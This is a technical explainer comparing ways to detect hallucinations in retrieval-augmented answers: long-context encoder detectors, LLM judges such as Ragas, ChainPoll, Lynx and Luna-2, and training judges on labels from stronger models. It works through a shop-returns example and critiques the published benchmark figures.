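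LettuceDetect doesn't need to split RAGTruth inputs into windows. Kovács and Recski set a limit of 4,096 tokens, and the inputs average 801 tokens, with a maximum of 2,632. Every answer token can draw on all the passages at once, so the model could learn to add up running times or apply an amendment. In later versions of the design, a single hallucinated span is enough to flag the response, which is the same as comparing the minimum support with 0.5. If LettuceDetect uses this rule too, it shares Luna's weakness on long answers.

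LettuceDetect's larger version beats Luna on RAGTruth, with a response-level F1 of 79.2% against 65.4%. But LettuceDetect trained on RAGTruth's own human labels, while Luna trained on other data labeled by GPT-4-turbo, so the gap doesn't show that entailment training is useless. A fair test would train the same encoder on the same labels with and without the entailment step.

The design transfers easily to other encoders. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) applies it to mmBERT, a multilingual relative of ModernBERT, and adds Danish and Icelandic to the seven languages LettuceDetect already covered. Entailment models are also in use again, this time to support token-level detectors. vLLM (2025), an open-source project for running language models, describes a pipeline that first sorts requests by whether they need a factual check, so that it can skip creative writing and code.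 A token-level detector then marks unsupported text in the answers to the remaining requests, and an entailment model helps explain the flags.

### Extending an encoder to 32,000 tokens

Many documents don't fit into 8,192 tokens. *Fast and Faithful* (Liu, He et al., 2026) reports that contracts often have 15,000 to 30,000 tokens and clinical trial reports 20,000 to 50,000. A judge that cuts off the excess may never receive the clause that an answer relies on. The paper describes a ModernBERT detector that accepts 32,768 tokens. The detector comes from vLLM's Semantic Router project, and several of the project's developers co-wrote the paper.

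ModernBERT represents a token's position by rotating parts of its vector. Each part rotates by an angle equal to its own rate multiplied by the position, so attention between two tokens depends on the distance between them. Distances beyond 8,192 tokens produce combinations of angles that did not occur in training. Liu and colleagues avoid these with a method called YaRN, which divides the slow rates by a scaling factor. For a fourfold extension the factor is 4, so a distance of 20,000 tokens produces the slow rotations that 5,000 tokens produced before. The fast rates, which help tell neighbouring words apart, stay the same.

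The encoder then needs further training on long texts. The usual method, masked language modelling, hides some tokens and trains the model to restore them. Nearby words are often enough to guess a hidden token, so this training does little to reward attention to distant text and can overwrite what the model had learned about it. Liu and colleagues instead hide tokens whose best clue is far away. They find tokens that occur in both halves of a document and hide them in the second half. In their example, the model reads in the first half that the shuttle *Discovery* launched the Hubble telescope, and has to restore the shuttle's name thousands of tokens later. In a variant, they choose a few early tokens as anchors and hide later repetitions of them.

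They also add a penalty for changing weights that the original model depends on, a technique known as elastic weight consolidation. If wᵢ is a weight and wᵢ* its value before the extension, the total loss is

L = L_MLM + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here L_MLM is the ordinary loss for restoring hidden tokens and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ, the Fisher information, estimates how much the model's predictions depend on weight i, so the penalty is larger for changes to important weights. A low learning rate and a single pass through the data limit the changes further.

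To test the extension, Liu and colleagues had the model restore a missing token using a clue placed a known distance away. After ordinary training, accuracy dropped sharply once the clue was more than about 1,000 tokens away. With the new masking and the penalty, the model remained reliable up to about 2,000 tokens. Both versions struggled at 4,000 or more. This is a serious limitation for a 32,000-token judge because the answer comes at the end of the input. In a document of 17,500 tokens, only about a ninth of the text is within 2,000 tokens of the answer. The detector may do better at checking claims than at restoring words, but accepting a long input does not guarantee that it can use all of it.

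### Loss and training data

Liu and colleagues next fine-tuned the extended encoder to label answer tokens, as LettuceDetect does, and compared several choices on RAGTruth. They report only the direction of the effects, not their size.

Ordinary cross-entropy gave the best F1, even though hallucinated tokens are much rarer than supported ones. The researchers also tried a loss that weighted hallucinated tokens heavily, and focal loss, which reduces the influence of tokens that the model already classifies with confidence. Both raised recall but sharply lowered precision, because the model flagged many supported tokens. However, the project's model card for a nearly identical detector, *ModernBERT-base-32k Hallucination Detector*, lists a weighted cross-entropy. The card doesn't give the weights, which may have been mild.

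More training data helped only when it resembled the answers to be judged. In the question-answering datasets that Liu and colleagues added, 89% to 100% of examples contain a hallucination, compared with 43% in RAGTruth. A model trained on them flagged too much, and its F1 fell. Datasets in which a model describes structured data, such as a restaurant's listing, had a mix closer to RAGTruth's and improved the results. The card lists 3,500 such examples alongside 17,790 from RAGTruth.

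The card also lists a maximum fine-tuning length of 8,192 tokens. RAGTruth's documents are far shorter, so this detector learned to recognise hallucinations almost entirely from short inputs. Its performance on long inputs depends on how well that skill carries over to the extended encoder.

### Early exit

Each layer of the encoder takes a lot of computation when the input is long, so Liu and colleagues let the detector stop early. They attach small adapters to some of the intermediate layers. Each adapter normalises every token's vector and passes it through two linear layers with a non-linear function between them. The adapters are trained to reproduce the full model's predictions, while the encoder's weights stay fixed. The operator can choose which of these layers to stop at.

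| Last layer used | Share of full computation | Response-level F1 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 (full model) | 100% | 95.5% | 1.0× |
| 16 | 73% | 92.8% | 1.4× |
| 11 | 50% | 81.2% | 2.0× |
| 6 | 27% | 48.2% | 3.3–3.9× |

Stopping at layer 16 looks like a good trade-off between speed and accuracy, while stopping at layer 6 makes the judge too inaccurate to be useful. Stopping at layer 16 cuts the time per answer from 2.1 to 1.5 milliseconds at 512 tokens and from 63 to 47 milliseconds at 24,000 tokens, a speedup of 1.3 to 1.4 times in both cases. Liu and colleagues write that early exit speeds up long inputs more than short ones, but at layer 16 this is true only of the number of milliseconds saved.

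The F1 scores in the table come from validation data and are much higher than the 77.0% that the paper reports on RAGTruth's test set. The training data may explain the difference. According to *ModernBERT-32K Hallucination Detector with Early Exit Adapters*, the adapters belong to a "combined" model trained on RAGTruth and HaluEval, another collection of hallucinations. If the validation set also includes HaluEval, and HaluEval's errors are easier to spot, the scores would be higher. The drop in F1 from stopping early on ordinary RAG answers could then differ from the drop shown in the table.

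### What happens when the context is cut off

RAGTruth's documents are too short to show any benefit from a longer input, so Liu and colleagues built a test from existing stories, magazine articles and government reports of 8,000 to 24,000 tokens. A language model wrote answers about these documents and inserted hallucinations into half of the answers. The researchers labelled the errors automatically. The test has 337 samples with an average length of about 17,500 tokens.

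The comparison model, which the card identifies as LettuceDetect, takes up to 8,192 tokens, so it truncated 320 of the samples. Its recall for hallucinations was 0.06 and its F1 was 0.10. The 32K model truncated none and had a recall of 0.55 and an F1 of 0.50. Its precision works out to about 0.46, so fewer than half of its flags were correct. It also missed 45% of the hallucinations.

The difference is large, but the truncating model flagged very little, which is unexpected. A model that never receives the evidence for a claim should tend to label the claim unsupported, producing false alarms. Liu and colleagues attribute the model's misses to evidence beyond the cut-off, but this doesn't explain why missing evidence would make an invented claim look supported. The model may default to "supported", the more common label in its training, when nothing in the context bears on a claim.

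Truncation may also have removed the answers. The answer comes last in the input, and sample code on the model card joins the three parts into one string and drops any excess, by default from the end. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, this would delete the answer from nearly every sample in the test. The recall of 0.06 is close to the 5% of samples that fit without truncation. The paper describes the test too briefly to tell whether this happened. If it did, the low recall doesn't measure how LettuceDetect handles missing evidence.

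Liu and colleagues also argue that checking a document in chunks fails when the evidence is spread across sections, but their comparison did not include a chunked judge, such as LettuceDetect with Luna's windows, which would have had access to every part of each document. The test therefore shows an advantage over reading only the beginning, but does not measure how much a single long input gains over windows. Sufficiently long inputs still need windows. *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026), which describes the wider system, splits inputs above 32,000 tokens into chunks that overlap by 128 tokens by default, which reduces the risk of cutting a sentence off from the words around it.

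The longer input came with some loss of accuracy on short documents. On RAGTruth, the 32K model had a token-level F1 of 0.534, compared with 0.616 for the large version of LettuceDetect, and a response-level F1 of 77.0%, compared with 79.2%. Much of the gap probably reflects size, because the 32K model uses the smaller ModernBERT. In the model card's comparison with the small version of LettuceDetect, a nearly identical 32K detector scored 0.538 against 0.563 at token level and 76.6% against 76.0% at response level. It was therefore about as good at deciding whether an answer contained a hallucination, but somewhat worse at marking which words were wrong.

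As expected, missing evidence does cause false alarms in work on programming assistants. *Beyond Document Grounding* (Kovács, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of answers about code, documentation and the output of software tools. A correct answer about code often mentions a function defined in another file. If the context leaves that file out, the function looks invented. In a small trial, an LLM judge treated truncated context as evidence that references were fabricated. The researchers therefore added the missing definitions to the context and looked up the real function signatures for outside libraries.

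They then trained two detectors on the same data. One is an encoder like LettuceDetect, with 307 million parameters and a limit of 8,192 tokens. The other is a generative model that writes out the unsupported passages, with 2 billion parameters and a limit of 32,768 tokens. The scores are span-level F1, computed from character overlap.

| Source of the answers | Encoder | Generative detector |
|---|---|---|
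| RAGTruth | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Programming code | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Output of software tools | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Research papers | 0.58 | 0.75 |

The generative detector was better on every source in the test. Its longer input limit can't explain its lead on RAGTruth, where every input fits into 8,192 tokens, so that lead must come from its size or design. On code, the encoder was slightly more precise (0.62 against 0.60), but it found only 43% of the hallucinated text, compared with 61% for the generative detector.

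## How does an LLM judge produce a groundedness score?

An LLM judge is a language model, often of the same kind as the one that wrote the answer. It receives written instructions with the context, question and answer, and generates its verdict as text. A developer can build one by writing a prompt, without labelled examples. Depending on the prompt, the result may be a yes or no, a rating, a list of checked claims or a share of votes.

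Suppose a shop's returns policy allows customers to return unopened items within 30 days for a full refund. Under the policy, refunds take five working days and return postage is free within the UK. A customer asks how returns work, and the RAG system answers: "You can return unopened items within 30 days and get a full refund. Refunds take five working days, and return postage is free worldwide." The answer makes four claims. The policy supports the 30-day limit, the full refund and the five working days, but not the free worldwide postage.

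### One verdict on the whole answer

The simplest prompt contains a definition of groundedness, the context, the answer, and an instruction to give a single verdict. The correct verdict for the returns answer is "no", because one unsupported claim is enough to fail the strict definition.

Databricks, which sells a data and AI platform, offers a judge of this kind, the *RetrievalGroundedness judge*. According to its documentation, it returns "yes" if the answer is grounded and "no" if it contains hallucinations, along with a written rationale that lists the supported and unsupported statements and quotes the context. The rationale for the returns answer should therefore list the postage claim as unsupported, but the result would be the same "no" if all four claims were invented.

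Customers can replace the language model behind this judge, which may change the verdicts. *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a test of RAG on Canadian case law, used Google's Gemini as its judge and then repeated the evaluation with two open models. Their verdicts on individual claims correlated with Gemini's at 0.68 and 0.73. If verdicts are yes or no and two judges each accept 78% of claims, which is close to the rates in part of that study, a correlation of 0.68 means they disagree on about one claim in nine. A groundedness score therefore depends on the judge model as well as the prompt.

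A judge can also be prompted for a rating. Palnikov and Gavrilova's judge rated support on a scale with 4 as the passing mark, and *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) tried a prompt for a score from 0 to 10. The prompt includes the instruction that unsupported claims "should be penalized", but doesn't specify by how much, so a 7 for the returns answer would be as defensible as a 4.

### Counting the supported claims

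The main method in the Ragas paper, which is also the name of an open-source evaluation library, avoids this vagueness by checking one claim at a time. It has three steps:

1. Give a language model the question and the answer, and have it turn each sentence of the answer into one or more short statements.
2. Give it the context and the list of statements, and have it write a brief explanation and then a yes or no for each.
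3. Divide the number of supported statements, |V|, by the total number, |S|, to get the score F = |V| / |S|.

The returns answer scores 3/4, or 0.75. Including the question in step 1 lets the model expand a fragment such as "25 years old" into a full claim, which entailment models can't do by themselves. The verdicts in step 2 are text, so software has to parse them before counting them. *Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) treats the parser as a separate component of the method, because a reply in the wrong format can make the score wrong even if its judgement is sound.

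Es and colleagues tested Ragas on questions about 50 Wikipedia pages. For each question, ChatGPT wrote one answer with the page's introduction as context and one without it, and two people decided which was more faithful. Ragas matched their choice in 95% of cases, the 0-to-10 prompt in 72%, and a prompt that simply asked for the better answer in 54%, barely above chance. All three used the same GPT-3.5 model, so the difference comes from the method. But comparing an answer written with the context to one written without it is much easier than finding one wrong word in a good answer. The test also did not check whether a score of 0.75 meant that three quarters of the claims had support.

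The score also depends on how the model splits the answer. If it puts the 30-day limit and the full refund into one statement, two of the returns answer's three statements are supported and the answer scores 0.67. If it separates "customers can return unopened items" from the time limit, four of five are supported and the answer scores 0.80. Worse, if the model shortens the last claim to "return postage is free", it removes the error before the check begins, and the answer may score 1.

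Whether splitting improves the verdicts seems to depend on the judge. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, by researchers at Vectara and several universities, compared the Ragas verification prompt with two prompts that judge a whole summary at once. The table gives balanced accuracy, averaged over four sets of human-labeled summaries.

| Judge | Separate claims | Whole summary, first prompt | Whole summary, second prompt |
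|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 65.4% | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 67.8% | 58.6% | 58.2% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 72.3% | 74.4% | 73.2% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 70.8% | 67.4% | 75.3% |
| GPT-4o | 73.0% | 76.6% | 77.4% |
| o3-mini (high reasoning) | 72.1% | 75.0% | 76.2% |

Judging claims separately improved the small Llama model's performance by more than nine points and reduced GPT-4o's by about four. The small model had help, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama split the answers into claims for every judge. The prompts also differ in wording, so the gaps don't reflect the effect of splitting alone.

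*FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner comparison because it changed only each judge's input. GPT-4.1 split the claims into smaller facts, and a claim passed only if all of its facts did. Across ten judges, splitting changed the macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for grounded and hallucinated claims, by between −0.2 and +0.5 points. The inputs were already single claims, so there was less to gain than with a long answer. Still, stronger judges seem to need splitting less, and its main remaining use may be to show a reader which claim failed.

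The share of supported claims also doesn't measure completeness. If the RAG system drops the sentence about refund times and postage, its score rises from 0.75 to 1. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) compared models by the share of their claims that were correct and by an F1 score that also accounts for how many of the required facts they included. The two measures ranked the models differently in each of the three languages tested.

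### Polling the judge

A language model usually picks its next word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce "yes" on one run and "no" on the next. *ChainPoll* (Friel and Sanyal, 2023), the method behind Galileo's context adherence score, uses this variation. It prompts GPT-3.5 to work through the answer step by step and then decide whether it contains a hallucination. It repeats this several times, typically five, and reports the share of runs that produced "yes". If four of five runs flag the problem with the postage, the returns answer scores 0.80.

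The order of the output matters because a language model generates text from left to right, so the verdict can depend on the written reasoning only if the reasoning comes first. Some earlier methods put the verdict first, and the explanation could then only justify a decision already made. Friel and Sanyal also found in early experiments that yes-or-no questions worked better than numeric ratings, though they give no figures.

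Five runs allow only six possible scores, and chance affects which one an answer gets. Suppose a judge flags the returns answer in 70% of runs, independently each time. The answer will score 0.80 about 36% of the time and 0.60 about 31% of the time, and the majority will be right 84% of the time. More runs would make the score vary less but would not remove a mistake that every run makes. If the model consistently misses the difference between "within the UK" and "worldwide", all five runs will pass the answer and the score will be 0.

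Friel and Sanyal treat the scores only as a ranking, not as probabilities. A higher score means the answer is more likely to be hallucinated. Galileo's product reverses the scale, so a score near 1 means the answer is grounded.

### Why the numbers are not interchangeable

The designs described so far produce the following results for the same answer, assuming the judge assesses each claim correctly and four of ChainPoll's five runs flag the answer.

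| Method | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict | "no" | The answer contains something unsupported |
| Ragas | 0.75 | Three quarters of the claims have support |
| ChainPoll, as published | 0.80 | Four of five runs found a hallucination |
| ChainPoll, reversed | 0.20 | One of five runs found the answer grounded |

The 0.75 and the 0.80 are close, but a higher score means a more grounded answer in Ragas and a less grounded one in ChainPoll. Reversing ChainPoll's score doesn't make the two comparable. With a threshold of 0.5, Ragas still passes the answer and ChainPoll still fails it, though neither method has made an error. An operator who switches from one to the other and keeps the threshold will change what counts as acceptable.

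Published comparisons can have the same problem. *Lynx* (Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues, 2024) compared Ragas with judges that return a pass or a fail, and counted an answer as hallucinated only if its Ragas score was below 50%. The answer about returns would pass under this rule, as would any answer with one false claim among several true ones. A stricter rule would pass only answers that score 1, but a single mistake in splitting an answer into claims or checking them would fail a sound answer.

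Averaging over many answers hides the difference further. If a system gives ten answers of ten claims each, the average Ragas score is 0.90 both when every answer has one unsupported claim, so that none is fully grounded, and when nine answers are fully grounded and the tenth is entirely invented.

### Showing the judge human verdicts on the same source

All of these prompts leave the judge to decide what counts as support. FaithJudge, which the Vectara researchers introduced in their leaderboard paper, gives the judge examples that people have marked. The examples come from FaithBench, for which ten language models each summarised the same 75 articles. Annotators marked the unsupported passages in every summary, linked them to the source and labelled them as unwanted, benign or questionable. General knowledge supports a benign hallucination, but the article doesn't.

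To judge one summary, FaithJudge puts the other nine summaries of the same article into the prompt, with their annotations. If the returns policy were one of the articles, the judge might receive another model's answer in which a person had marked "free postage to any country" as unsupported. The judge could then catch "free worldwide" much more easily. Such examples help, probably because different models get the same details of a text wrong.

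With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, the method raised balanced accuracy on FaithBench from 68.8% with the better of the two whole-summary prompts to 84.0%, excluding benign and questionable cases. When those cases were included and counted as hallucinations, accuracy rose from 65.2% to 77.6%. On three kinds of RAGTruth answers, the method added between 4 and 10 points. The examples did not always help a small model. Llama-3.1 8B stayed at about 61% on FaithBench, no better than its best result without them.

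Giving the judge more examples helped it catch more hallucinations but slightly increased false alarms. It still flagged too few summaries, passing 50 of the 84 whose worst error was benign. This would matter to anyone who applies the strict definition of groundedness.

FaithJudge needs annotated answers for every source, so it suits a benchmark where new models summarise the same articles. A live RAG system retrieves a new set of passages for almost every question, and nobody has annotated answers based on those passages.

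Guidance about the particular question may help a judge more than general guidance. *MISHAP-Bench* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about audio, added components to a groundedness judge one at a time and measured its agreement with people. A rubric written for each question gave the largest improvement. Human-annotated examples and a better prompt improved agreement further, while web search changed little. The finished judge's agreement with people was 4.2 percentage points lower than people's agreement with each other.

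The FaithJudge researchers also tried voting among different models. *GauntletScore* (2026) observes that most automated checkers return one model's judgement, and even ChainPoll polls the same model repeatedly. Different models should be less likely to make the same mistakes. A vote among o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick had a higher balanced accuracy than o3-mini alone on three of four sets of answers, by between 0.7 and 3.1 points, but was 1.6 points lower on the fourth, question answering. Vectara concluded that these results did not justify paying for three judges.

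### Lynx: fine-tuned to reason first

Fine-tuning can build the instructions and examples into the model. Patronus AI, which sells evaluation tools, made Lynx by fine-tuning the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. The training set had 2,400 answers, with explanations written by GPT-4o.

Lynx receives the question, the document and the answer. It outputs two fields, first its reasoning as bullet points and then PASS or FAIL. For the returns answer, it should note that the policy limits free postage to the UK and then output FAIL.

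The prompt also states that the question does not count as background information. This guards against false assumptions in the question, which can mislead an entailment model. For example, if a customer asks why worldwide returns are free, Lynx is explicitly instructed not to assume that they are. It still uses the question to understand what the answer is about.

Writing out the reasoning is most useful when no single passage is enough to check the answer. In one of Ravi and colleagues' examples, the context is a report on an American football game between the Rams and the Chiefs, and the question is which team kicked the longest field goal. The answer being judged is "Rams". A judge has to find that the Rams' kicker scored from 41 yards and the Chiefs' kicker from 42, assign each kick to the right team and compare the numbers. An encoder has to do this within a fixed number of layers,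 while a generative judge can write down each step and use it in the next. It could also add up the running times of three films, which the entailment models failed to do.

Fine-tuning also teaches a model to keep to the output format. Llama-2-Chat-13B, an older model, had an accuracy of 3.3% on Ravi and colleagues' test with the same prompt, far below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. Its accuracy was so low because its replies didn't follow the required structure, so the software couldn't extract a verdict. After fine-tuning, its accuracy was 77.8%.

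### Luna-2: a small adapter and one token

Galileo instead removed the written reasoning. *Luna-2* (Goel, Dsouza and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's successor to Luna. The first Luna required a separate copy of the whole model for each property it measured. Luna-2 shares one small generative model, such as Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, among all the properties and adds a separate LoRA adapter for each, such as groundedness, tone or the leaking of personal data.

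In LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, the added parameters form a small correction to some of the original weights. Let W be a weight matrix with d rows and k columns. LoRA replaces it with

W′ = W + (α/r) · B · A

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and α scales the correction. Only A and B change in training. Goel and colleagues normally set both r and α to 16, so the scale is 1. For a matrix of 3,000 by 3,000, the adapter trains 96,000 numbers instead of 9 million. Goel and colleagues put a complete adapter at about 3% of the base model's size, which is more than this arithmetic suggests but still small enough to keep hundreds of adapters on one graphics processor. To switch from judging groundedness to judging tone, the system only has to use a different adapter.

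The groundedness prompt contains the question, the answer and the documents, and ends with an instruction to respond with true or false. Luna-2 processes it once and never writes a sentence. Like any generative model, it ends this pass with a raw number, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which shows how strongly it favours that token as the next one. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If s_true and s_false are the logits for the two possible answers and Z is the sum of e^s over the whole vocabulary, then

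P(true) = e^(s_true) / Z and P(false) = e^(s_false) / Z

Luna-2 ignores all other tokens and divides P(true) by the sum of the two. Z cancels, which leaves

score = e^(s_true) / (e^(s_true) + e^(s_false))

With logits of 2.0 for "true" and 0.5 for "false", the score is 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65) = 0.82. Dividing the numerator and denominator by e^(s_true) gives 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_true − s_false))), the same formula that the first HHEM applies to its single raw number. Only the difference between the logits matters, so logits of 12.0 and 10.5 also give 0.82.

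The score therefore can't show whether some other word was more probable than "true" or "false". Probabilities of 0.0082 for "true" and 0.0018 for "false" would again produce 0.82, even though 99% of the probability would be on other tokens. Goel and colleagues write that training pushes the probability of irrelevant tokens towards zero, but their loss function uses the same ratio, from which Z has cancelled, so it doesn't penalise those tokens. This does little harm in practice because the score doesn't depend on them either.

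The training labels apply to the whole answer, so the 0.82 expresses how strongly the model leans towards "fully supported", not a share of claims or votes. An ideal Luna-2 would give the returns answer a score near 0, the same as an answer with four false claims.

The adapter is essential to this design. When Goel and colleagues prompted the same Llama model for one token without fine-tuning, its F1 for groundedness was 0.43, compared with 0.95 for Luna-2. Luna-2's score is less impressive than it looks, because about 88% of the test answers are grounded. If grounded answers are the positive class, a judge that labels every answer grounded would score 0.94.

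### What the written reasoning buys

Luna-2's single-token output comes with no explanation, so if it gives the returns answer a low score, someone still has to find the problem. Lynx writes out its reasoning, and a reviewer can check its statement about UK postage against the policy in seconds. Friel and Sanyal acknowledge that written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its verdict, but they argue that a correct argument still helps the reader wherever it came from. This is less reassuring when the verdict is wrong, since the model may then argue fluently for it.

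Given the same weights and input, Luna-2 produces essentially the same score each time, while a judge that samples its reasoning can produce different scores. A developer can reduce this variation by having the judge always choose the most probable token, as Ravi and colleagues did when they tested Lynx. Scores may still vary if the judge runs on another company's service, because the company may change the model. It is easier to set a threshold on a repeatable score, but a judge can also repeat the same error.

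The clearest difference is in speed. A model can process all its input tokens in parallel, but has to generate its output one token at a time. Generating a 150-token explanation therefore takes about 150 steps, while Luna-2 takes one. Galileo measured the following figures itself, on a task with inputs averaging 1,250 tokens.

| Judge | Cost of 1,000 evaluations | Time for one evaluation |
|---|---|---|
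| Luna-2 (3 billion parameters) | $0.01 | 150 ms |
| GPT-4.1 mini | $0.75 | 2,800 ms |
| GPT-4.1 | $3.60 | 3,000 ms |
| Gemini 3 Pro, low reasoning | $5.85 | 6,900 ms |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $8.20 | 6,700 ms |

A judge that takes 150 milliseconds can check an answer before the customer sees it. A delay of three seconds or more is noticeable in a chat, so judges that slow are better suited to reviewing answers after they are sent.

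The cost figures are less certain. The paper's text gives $2.00 for 1,000 evaluations with GPT-4.1, not $3.60. The $2.00 is probably the price the paper gives for a million input tokens. A thousand evaluations use 1.25 million input tokens, which would cost $2.50 before any output. The $3.60 must also be for a single run of the judge, because the three runs that Goel and colleagues used in their accuracy tests would cost $7.50 for input alone. Polling would therefore widen the cost gap.

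Luna-2's speed also depends on the length of the context. The 3-billion-parameter version takes 1.2 seconds for 15,000 tokens and 20 seconds for 100,000 on an A100, the graphics processor used for the 150-millisecond measurement. On a faster H100, it takes 0.6 and 6 seconds. With very long documents, processing the input takes most of the time, so leaving out the explanation saves relatively little.

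The table also compares a small model on Galileo's own hardware with much larger models on other companies' services, so the single token doesn't explain the whole difference. FaithLens, an 8-billion-parameter judge built by Si and colleagues, writes out its reasoning. They put its cost at $0.10 for 1,200 evaluations on a rented processor, compared with $11.40 for GPT-4.1. That is about eight cents per thousand evaluations, several times Luna-2's figure but roughly a hundredth of GPT-4.1's. The two papers use different inputs and accounting, but most of the saving seems to come from using a small model.

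### Rewarding explanations and exact spans

FaithLens is also one of several recent judges trained partly by reinforcement learning. Lynx, by contrast, learned to imitate explanations written by GPT-4o. In reinforcement learning, the judge writes its own explanations and gets a numerical reward for the result, so it can discover reasoning that works better than the reasoning in example explanations.

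The model first imitates a filtered set of explanations from a larger model. It then receives a document and a claim, and generates several complete outputs, each with private reasoning, an explanation for the user and a verdict. Each output can earn three points:

- one if the verdict matches the reference label,
- one if the explanation leads a weaker model to the correct verdict,
- one if the output has the required format.

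The weaker model is a Llama-3.1 8B without the extra training. It receives the document, the claim and the explanation, and judges whether the claim is grounded. Suppose the claim is that return postage is free worldwide. One output correctly rejects the claim and explains that the policy covers only the UK. The weaker model then rejects the claim too, so the output earns 3 points. A second output also rejects the claim, but its explanation is so vague that the weaker model still accepts the claim, so it earns 2. A third accepts the claim and misleads the weaker model as well, so it earns only the 1 point for format. The average score is 2, so training makes outputs like the first more likely and outputs like the third less likely.

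FaithLens's macro-F1 over 12 test sets was 86.4%, close to the 86.1% of GPT-5.2, the best general model in the comparison. Removing the reinforcement stage lowered it to 82.6%, and removing only the reward for explanations lowered it to 85.7%. Removing that reward had a larger effect on the explanations, whose average rating by GPT-4.1 fell from 90.4 to 84.7. People compared 120 of the explanations with GPT-4o's and found FaithLens's more informative in 47% of cases and GPT-4o's in 12%.

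An explanation consisting only of "the document does not support this claim" could earn the reward without giving any evidence, because it could still lead the weaker model to the right verdict. The human comparison suggests that FaithLens's explanations usually offer more than this, but the reward doesn't require it. FaithLens also judges one claim at a time, so a long answer still has to be split into claims if the user wants to know which part failed.

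*SOPO* (2026) rewards a judge for finding the exact words that are wrong. It trains a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model on RAGTruth, with a larger Qwen model providing feedback over several turns. The reward is the F1 between the passages the judge marks and those people marked, averaged over the turns so that earlier corrections receive more reward. If people marked "worldwide" in the returns answer and the judge marked "free worldwide", counting characters as RAGTruth does would give a precision of 9/14, a recall of 1 and a reward of 0.78. A judge that rejected the answer because of the refund period would receive no reward, though it would receive the full reward if only the verdict counted. The response-level comparison includes Ragas, Luna, LettuceDetect and TruLens, another evaluation tool.

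*ThinknCheck* (2026) trains a compact judge with LoRA adapters, as Luna-2 does, but its training examples include a few short sentences of reasoning before a one-word YES or NO. A judge like this is slower than Luna-2, but it gives an explanation that a person can check.

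## How are judges trained on labels from stronger models?

Fine-tuned judges such as Luna and Lynx learn from answers already labeled for groundedness. People labeled RAGTruth's 18,000 answers, but human annotation is slow, and a developer would have to pay for it again for each new kind of document, such as contracts or medical papers. Many developers therefore have a stronger language model, the teacher, label the answers, and train a small judge, the student, to predict those labels. The student costs far less to run, but it learns to reproduce the teacher's standard for groundedness and the teacher's mistakes.

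### How GPT-4 labelled Luna's training data

Belyi and colleagues started with question-answering datasets from customer support, finance, biomedical research, law and general knowledge. They kept the questions and documents, ignored the original answers, and had GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku each write new ones. Both were cheap models that a business might have used at the time. The researchers set a high sampling temperature, which makes word choice more random, to encourage varied answers and some natural hallucinations.

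The labelling had four steps:

1. Software splits the context and the answer into sentences.
2. GPT-4-turbo reasons step by step, gives a verdict on the whole answer, and lists the context sentences that support each answer sentence.
3. If the verdict on the whole answer conflicts with the verdicts on its sentences, GPT-4-turbo labels the answer again, up to three times.
4. Fewer than 2% of answers still conflict after that, mostly because a sentence is only partly supported. Such sentences count as unsupported.

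The answer about the shop's returns policy could cause this kind of conflict. Its second sentence combines the correct refund period with the false claim that return postage is free worldwide. GPT-4-turbo might fail the answer as a whole but still list the policy's line on refunds as support for that sentence. Under the final rule, the whole sentence is marked as unsupported, so Luna would learn from this example that "Refunds take five working days" is a hallucination, even though it is correct according to the policy.

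Step 3 only catches cases where GPT-4-turbo's labels at the two levels conflict. If it misreads a table the same way at both levels, the wrong label passes the check. The 2% is therefore not an estimate of how many labels are wrong.

Linking sentences and statements that the documents lack the answer count as "generally supported". RAGBench follows the same procedure, and the prompt Friel and colleagues published for it adds codes for arithmetic and for well-known facts, such as a mathematical formula. The code for well-known facts is more lenient than RAGTruth's rule on true but unsupported additions, so a student model trained on such labels can learn to accept some of these additions.

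Luna's training data has about 75,000 examples, including 38,000 from finance and 1,500 from law. Only 6% of the legal answers contain hallucinations, so Luna was trained on roughly 90 legal hallucinations.

Belyi and colleagues also trained a version on only part of the general-knowledge and biomedical data. It did as well as the full model on legal answers, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.78. On finance answers, its AUROC was only 0.64, compared with 0.82 for the full model, probably because its training data contained no tables. A student model can therefore generalize to some new subjects, but not reliably to a new kind of document.

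### RAGBench and its check against people

RAGBench, Galileo's public dataset, has about 100,000 examples from 12 sources. They include research abstracts, commercial contracts, manuals for a Jeep and a Samsung television, posts from IBM's technical forums, company financial reports and Wikipedia. Contexts range from about 100 to 11,000 tokens. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku again wrote most of the answers, using a prompt that didn't require them to stick to the context. GPT-4-turbo supplied the labels.

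The two papers report different shares of hallucinated answers, and neither explains why. Friel and colleagues put the share at about 1% in each of the two financial datasets and in the contracts. Belyi and colleagues, who drew on the same three datasets, report 5% for finance and 6% for law. The answers or the labelling prompt may have changed between the two papers. With so few hallucinations, even a small change in how the teacher labels could multiply the number of positive examples. At 1%, the teacher would have flagged only about 260 of the 26,000 training examples in the largest dataset. If all 260 flags were wrong but it missed no hallucinations, about 99% of its labels would still be correct.

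Friel and colleagues checked GPT-4-turbo's labels against human ones using DelucionQA, a set of questions about the 2023 Jeep Gladiator with answers from various language models. Human annotators had marked each answer sentence as supported by the car's manual, in conflict with it, or neither. GPT-4-turbo agreed with them on 93% of whole responses and 95% of spans.

These figures cover only the 421 answers that had no "neither" sentences. Friel and colleagues found that many "neither" sentences were filler or remarks that the manual lacked the information, which their own scheme treats as grounded. With all answers included, agreement on whole responses was 76%.

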